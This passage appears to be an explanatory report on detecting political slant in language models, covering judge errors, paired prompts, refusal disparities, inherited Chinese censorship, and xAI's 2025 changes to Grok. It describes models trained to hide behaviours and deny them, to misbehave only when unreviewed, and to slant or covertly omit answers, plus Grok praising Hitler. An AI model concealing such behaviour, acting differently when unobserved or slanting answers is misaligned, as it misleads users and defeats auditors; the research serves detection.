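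Yang and colleagues describe their reported rates as lower bounds because the judge misses more slanted answers than it wrongly flags. This is probably true of the overall rate, but it does not hold for every group of answers. With the same recall and specificity, the judge would overstate any true rate below about 3.4 percent, because it would wrongly flag more answers than it missed. For non-Chinese models describing less sensitive images, the reported rate was 0.37 percent. Correcting this with the assumed false-alarm rate of 2 percent would give a negative rate, so the judge must make fewer false alarms on such images than it does on average.

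Yang and colleagues also argue that comparisons between groups remain largely valid despite the judge's errors. If the judge detects the same share of each group's slanted answers, both measured rates shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. But this holds only if false alarms are negligible. In the example with true rates of 5 and 10 percent, a 2 percent false-alarm rate reduces the measured ratio from 2 to about 1.5.

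The problem is more serious when the judge's error rate differs between groups. In the sample the experts checked, Opus missed all six framed answers from non-Chinese models but only 17 of the 35 from Chinese models. GPT-5.5 missed about half in both groups. Six answers are very few, but the pattern suggests Opus exaggerated the difference between Chinese and other models, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

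Applying the same correction to every model would not fix this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared correction can produce systematic bias when the judge's accuracy differs between models. The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is 0.42 for Opus, so errors become about 2.4 times as large. Auditors who want to compare models should therefore have people check a sample of answers from each one.

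### Paired prompts and their limits

Paired prompts are the main remedy for an unreliable judge. If a judge tends to overestimate propaganda, it should do so for both answers in a pair, so the difference between its ratings will still be informative. Phan and colleagues used this method to produce their consistency scores for leading models. Frank also paired questions about Tiananmen with questions about Kent State, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970, and questions about Xinjiang with questions about the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

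All nine open-weight models that Frank tested scored about 1, or neutral, on the Western questions. Some models' high steering scores on the Chinese questions therefore can't come from a judge that rates all political writing as propaganda, but they could still come partly from a judge that rates answers about China more strictly. Frank's judges and human rater agreed almost completely about answers on Tiananmen but often disagreed about answers on the Uyghurs, so a judge's errors can vary by topic as well as by model.

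Pairing also allows a more sensitive statistical test. In McNemar's test, the auditor ignores pairs in which both answers are slanted or neither is, and counts only the mismatches. If *b* pairs have a slant only in the first answer and *c* pairs have one only in the second, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. If an auditor finds 60 mismatches in one direction and 35 in the other among 1,000 pairs, the statistic is 6.6. This is good evidence of uneven treatment, even though more than 90 percent of the pairs matched.

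Paired prompts share the main limit of audits built on lists of censored subjects, in that the auditor must already suspect the topic. A thousand pairs about protests and massacres would not show that a model slants its answers on rent caps.

### Searching for slants that nobody suspected

Auditors can partly automate the choice of what to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, February 2026) describes a search for biases that a model does not mention in its reasoning. A language model reads 30 examples of a task, such as loan applications, and suggests details that might affect the decision. For each detail, the software then rewrites many applications in two versions, one with the detail and one without, and has the audited model decide on both.

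The search reports a detail if it passes McNemar's test, corrected for the number of details tested, and if the model gives it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found known biases involving race and gender, and some that earlier researchers had not tested, such as a preference for job applicants who speak Spanish.

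These effects were often small. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's level of debt as an insurmountable concern in one answer and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable by itself, so an auditor could detect this framing shift only by comparing the two answers.

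The method would need changes for political audits, because it tests yes-or-no decisions and most political answers are prose. It also detects only slants that depend on some detail of the request. A model that began every answer about rent caps by mentioning the fall in construction would treat all users alike, so rewording the question would not expose the slant.

Another approach is to let an AI agent question the model freely. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 56 purpose-built models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained to deny it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. When it could only chat with the model, it guessed correctly 35.5 percent of the time. This rose to 58.0 percent with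 the best additional tool, which had another model write varied passages for the audited model to continue.

The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, succeeding in more than 80 percent of those cases with the best tool. Models trained on example conversations, which someone fine-tuning a model on partisan answers would normally use, were much harder to audit. A more capable agent might do better, but this one was allowed ten guesses, which is generous compared with a real audit, where nobody can confirm which guess is right.

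In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, in which the auditor can name a behaviour but doesn't know its trigger. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One left out clear risks, a form of soft censorship. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply for it, could not distinguish the five models from harmless versions.

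Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions on blatant examples of the behaviour, training only a small, random share of the parameters. When they trained 5 percent, every model that already had the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its harmless counterpart. Neither version learns the behaviour if too few parameters are trained, and both learn it if too many are.

The method also worked on a model from Sheshadri and colleagues that opposed AI regulation, although the training examples covered only a related theme. An auditor might similarly test for a hidden preference for growth by checking how quickly a model learns to write openly pro-growth answers. However, the auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model, a suitable comparison and a guess about the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

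### Answers that depend on the user

Most auditors send questions through a developer's programming interface, where the model has no information about the person asking. People who use ChatGPT's own app may get different answers because it can draw on their earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers that accounted for this. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 people in five American states let a browser extension ask political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts.

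The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory, so the researchers used the difference between the two memory-off answers as a baseline. Two AI judges from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of which ones drew on memory.

Two answers differed more in slant when one of them used memory than when neither did, by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone hardly changed, and the researchers attribute the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised.

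This is one of the few audits to have detected a subtle slant, but the results are preliminary. The effect is also tiny. A simple comparison of two separate groups would need almost 1,600 answers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations. The true effect of personalisation may be somewhat larger, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

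Answers that lean towards each user's own party don't serve one party's doctrine, so they aren't ideological capture. But the result shows a weakness in ordinary audits. If an installer slanted answers only for certain users, an auditor without those users' histories might miss the slant. Averaging over all users can also hide it, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

### Audits that miss unequal refusals

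Auditors who focus on the content of answers can make the opposite mistake and overlook refusals. Many discard refusals before measuring bias, because a sentence such as "I can't help with that" seems to contain nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost when refusals are discarded. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for instance whether to rent them a room or help them find housing.

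Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it refused North Korean prompts far more often than American ones. On questions about how it would feel, the model refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. On questions about what to do, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones. Kashif and colleagues gave the refusals to seven tools for measuring bias, including word lists and AI judges, and none identified the unequal treatment.

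Including the refusals often made the model look fairer, because most of the useful tools scored a polite refusal as unbiased. One AI judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, but the ratio fell to 2.03 when it also scored the refusals. One word list showed a larger gap with refusals included, but only because it contained "can", which its software matched inside every "can't". A better judge would have the same problem if it scored one response at a time, because a single refusal doesn't show whether the model would have answered the same question about someone else.

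Even counting refusals requires care. Twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans used a curly apostrophe in "can't", so the original search missed them. Leaving them out would have reduced the ratio on the second set of questions from 1.76 to 1.15 and made a large disparity look minor.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers. In a political audit, this would catch a model that refuses most requests to mock one party but writes equally sharp satire about both when it complies. They also suggest counting answers that open with a disclaimer separately. In the first set of questions, the models opened with a reminder that they were AI in 28 of 160 answers about Americans but only 8 of 137 about North Koreans, so hedging and refusal affected different groups.

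## Evidence of whether a slant was installed on purpose

A slant alone does not prove capture, because a model can also acquire one from its training text. Researchers have looked for signs of intent in training text, models' internal activity, and documents such as system prompts.

### Slant inherited from censored text

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tested whether Western models pick up Chinese censorship from the web. They asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta about more than a thousand subjects sensitive in China, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners. They wrote each prompt once in the Simplified characters used in mainland China and once in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar were identical, so translation can't explain a difference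 in the answers.

ChatGPT wrote about concentration camps and genocide when a prompt about the Uyghurs was in Traditional Chinese characters, but when the prompt was in Simplified characters, it described music, dance and festivals and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. The framing clearly shifted, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want that.

To measure such differences, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier, CensorshipDetector, to distinguish Chinese Wikipedia from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows Chinese censorship law. On news articles it was 91 percent accurate, labelling 93 percent of articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87 percent of articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. It flagged significantly more answers in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese from GPT-4o, two Gemini models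 and Llama 3.2. For two Claude models, it flagged many Traditional answers but almost no Simplified ones.

Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but they counted a positive result on any one of several tests as evidence. They also counted any difference in refusal rates, although most of the models refused Traditional prompts more often, the opposite of what censored training text should cause. If refusals are excluded, along with results that also appeared for a control set of random nouns, the Chinese-language prompts still give evidence of bias in five of the seven models.

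The slant probably comes from the training text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often train on, contained pages from 325 of the 326 government and state media sites that Ahmed and colleagues looked for. They acknowledge they can't establish the cause, because most of the developers don't publish their training data.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *State media control influences large language models* by searching the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 1.6 percent of documents matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer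 couldn't remove most of this text by excluding those sites.

They then gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on Chinese documents. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so the same articles might have less effect on a model that had seen more.

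Commercial models show the pattern that such training would produce. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Waight and colleagues also tested models in the languages of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern.

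Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. The results across countries support this view, because someone installing a single doctrine would have no reason to slant answers in favor of dozens of different governments, each in its own language.

A slant inherited from training data can still be deliberate. Waight and colleagues warn that states could publish text to influence models, which would let them install a slant without controlling the developer. The Chinese national standard also calls for providers to filter their training data, so censored text in a Chinese model may itself result from policy. The larger gap between Chinese and other models on sensitive images therefore fits both explanations.

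A slant that appears mainly in one language suggests that the model learned it from text in that language. Messing, a co-author of the study, compared nine newer models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". These results make deliberate training somewhat more likely, but a slant learned from Chinese text can also spread to English, as it did in the Llama 2 experiment.

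### Knowledge and policy inside open-weight models

A model might leave out the killings of 1989 because it never learned about them or because later training taught it not to mention them. Researchers can investigate which explanation is right in open-weight models by examining and changing the models' internal activity.

Frank began with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. He gave nine models 24 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 24 matched control questions, and the probes separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, probes separated food from technology just as well, and even separated questions that Frank had labelled at random. The perfect separation is therefore weak evidence of a built-in censorship mechanism.

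A probe can fit almost any labels on only 48 questions. In a plane, a straight line can divide three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't lie in a row. In the same way, a flat boundary in 47 dimensions can generally divide 48 points into any two groups, and Qwen3-8B's activity has 4,096 dimensions.

A better test is to train the probe on five topics and try it on a sixth. Random labels then give about 50 percent accuracy, while the real labels gave 94 to 100 percent at each model's best layer. The models seem to represent political sensitivity in general, but so does Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which scored 99 percent. Recognising a sensitive subject is therefore not a sign that anyone trained the model to censor it.

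Frank concludes that the developer of Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, never trained it to censor, because the model recognises sensitive questions but almost never refuses them. This conclusion is too strong, because Frank's steering scores don't cover Yi, and a model that rarely refuses can still slant its answers.

To see how recognition affects the answers, Frank took the average difference in activity between sensitive and control questions as a "political direction" and tried to remove it from four models. If *h* is the model's activity and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activity is

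*h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*.

Setting α to 1 would remove the direction exactly, because the activity along *v* becomes 1 − α times what it was. For Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20, and refusals disappeared at 8. At that value, the activity is seven times as strong as it was, in the opposite direction.

| Type of answer | Other three models, before | Other three models, after | Qwen3-8B, after |
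|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 47% | 53% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 16% | 22% | 0% |
| Evasive | 19% | 13% | 1% |
| Describes the wrong event | 0% | 0% | 39% |

Frank concludes that removing the direction lets the other three models (GLM-4-9B, a small DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini) give accurate answers. But the rise from 47 to 53 percent is only two more answers out of 32. There was also little refusal to remove, since these models had each refused only two to five of 48 questions. The result is consistent with the models holding accurate information that their answers leave out, but it's weak evidence for that.

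Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but invented facts. When asked about Tiananmen, for example, it described Pearl Harbor. Another 20 percent of its answers gave the wrong date, and many of the rest were vague or garbled. Frank attributes this to Qwen3-8B storing its knowledge of an event together with the signal that the event is sensitive, so that removing the signal damages the knowledge. The strength of the intervention may also have contributed, although removing a direction for ordinary safety refusals produced no answers about the wrong event.

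Qwen3-8B probably does store some of the facts. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a crosscoder, a network trained to represent the activity of two models with one set of features. Features are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Their version reserves some features for each model alone, which makes differences easier to find.

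One of Qwen's own features controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and pushing it the other way produced a more truthful answer, which a model that had never learned the facts couldn't have given. The example suggests that refusal and slanted framing can be two outputs of the same learned tendency, so someone who installs a slant and weakens one may get the other.

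Qwen's party-alignment feature appeared every time Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on these two models, but they make no claim about where it came from. They also found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Ordinary American web text could easily explain that feature, and Chinese web text could explain Qwen's. They found a similar feature to Qwen's in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen3 base, so both models may have inherited it from the same pretraining.

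Comparing a model before and after its developer fine-tuned it would be more informative, because a feature that appears only afterwards must come from the fine-tuning. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say that crosscoders can work poorly for this kind of comparison.

Refusals are often better evidence of intervention than slanted answers. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, but refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The web contains plenty of propaganda for a model to imitate but few refusals to answer questions, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of such refusals. Someone who installs a slant through framing instead can therefore more plausibly blame it on web data.

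### Rules and filters

Official rules can be direct evidence of what a state wants. China's interim measures on generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values". Pan and Xu therefore distinguish between biases that models inherit from society and restrictions that the government compels companies to apply. But a rule alone doesn't show what a company did to comply, or whether it changed the model.

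Filters leave clearer evidence. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba in March 2025. The researchers asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the companies' servers. They found filters on users' questions, search results and the models' answers. In some cases, the server sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before an error message replaced it.

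Censored training text can't explain why a filter blocked an answer that the model had already written. Somebody must have built the filter and decided what it should block. However, this establishes intent only for the blocking, and any slant in an answer that passes the filter may have another cause.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the best-documented case of someone changing a model's political answers on purpose. In February 2025, it briefly withheld results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval.

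A much blunter change followed on May 14, and readers could tell something was wrong without an audit. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

xAI's statement, which IT-Online quoted, said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company also said that the change had bypassed its usual review, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). If this is true, someone installed the slant on purpose but the company didn't want it. Outsiders have only xAI's word for the second part.

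After this incident, xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts. PolitiFact reported that in early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Unlike the change in May, these instructions didn't name a topic or a conclusion, and xAI added them openly.

Musk had also publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". On another occasion, Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to New England Public Media (2025).

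Fortune (2025) reported complaints from some users of a rightward tilt on July 8, after Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". A systematic comparison by the *New York Times* showed how far the tilt extended. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts xAI had used at different times. This is good evidence that the prompts caused the tilt, because the reporters could change the prompt themselves and compare the answers.

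By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Users who complained about a rightward tilt would have been unlikely to notice these leftward shifts.

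The counts alone are weaker evidence of a rightward push than they seem. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The wording of the instructions and the changes in particular answers are stronger evidence. With the May 16 prompt, Grok answered that it couldn't tell whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the evidence pointed to the left.

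A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so most of the public version's slant seems to come from its prompt. xAI says it aims for political neutrality, so it could argue that it was correcting an existing bias. The record shows that xAI changed Grok's politics deliberately, but whether the result serves a doctrine is a matter of judgment.

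The July changes also show that a slant can be hard to control through a prompt. Within days of the instruction to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Several of the milder changes, such as the answer on political violence, still amounted to taking a side, so they too went beyond a change of emphasis.

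Published prompts are useful evidence, but they can be incomplete. xAI partly blamed the antisemitic posts on a prompt line that began "You tell it like it is". Willison found that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history and suggested that the company publish new prompts automatically instead of by hand.

Reading a model's prompt also can't show everything the model learned in training. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that Grok 4 often looked up the positions of its owner, Elon Musk, before responding, even on whether to colonise Mars. Such a habit would favour the owner's views whether or not anyone had asked for it.

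### Telling capture from inheritance

Evidence helps distinguish the two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be captured or not. The auditor expects to find a pro-government slant in 90 percent of captured models and in 60 percent of the others, which may have inherited one. Finding the slant then raises the probability of capture only from 50 to 60 percent.

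Now suppose the auditor learns that the slant was absent after pretraining and appeared during fine-tuning. If this happens in 60 percent of slanted models that are captured and 10 percent of those that are not, the probability that the model is captured rises to 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the stage at which a slant appears can matter much more than its size.

Even this evidence would show only that the developer's training caused the slant, and the slant might reflect the raters' politics. Evidence of intent would have to come from the instructions to those raters, the scoring rules, the example answers or internal messages. For instance, if a developer had used the method of Phan and colleagues with one-sided reference answers, the instructions for writing those answers might settle whether the slant was intended.

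Developers of closed models usually withhold the weights, the pretrained version and the training text. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation policies together, which makes their effects hard for outsiders to separate.

Outsiders can still record a hosted model's answers regularly and watch for sudden changes. If the answers shift in every language a day after the owner complains about them, training text is an unlikely cause, because the web doesn't change that fast. Someone installing a slant could avoid a sudden change like this by waiting for the next major release, when many of the model's answers would change anyway.
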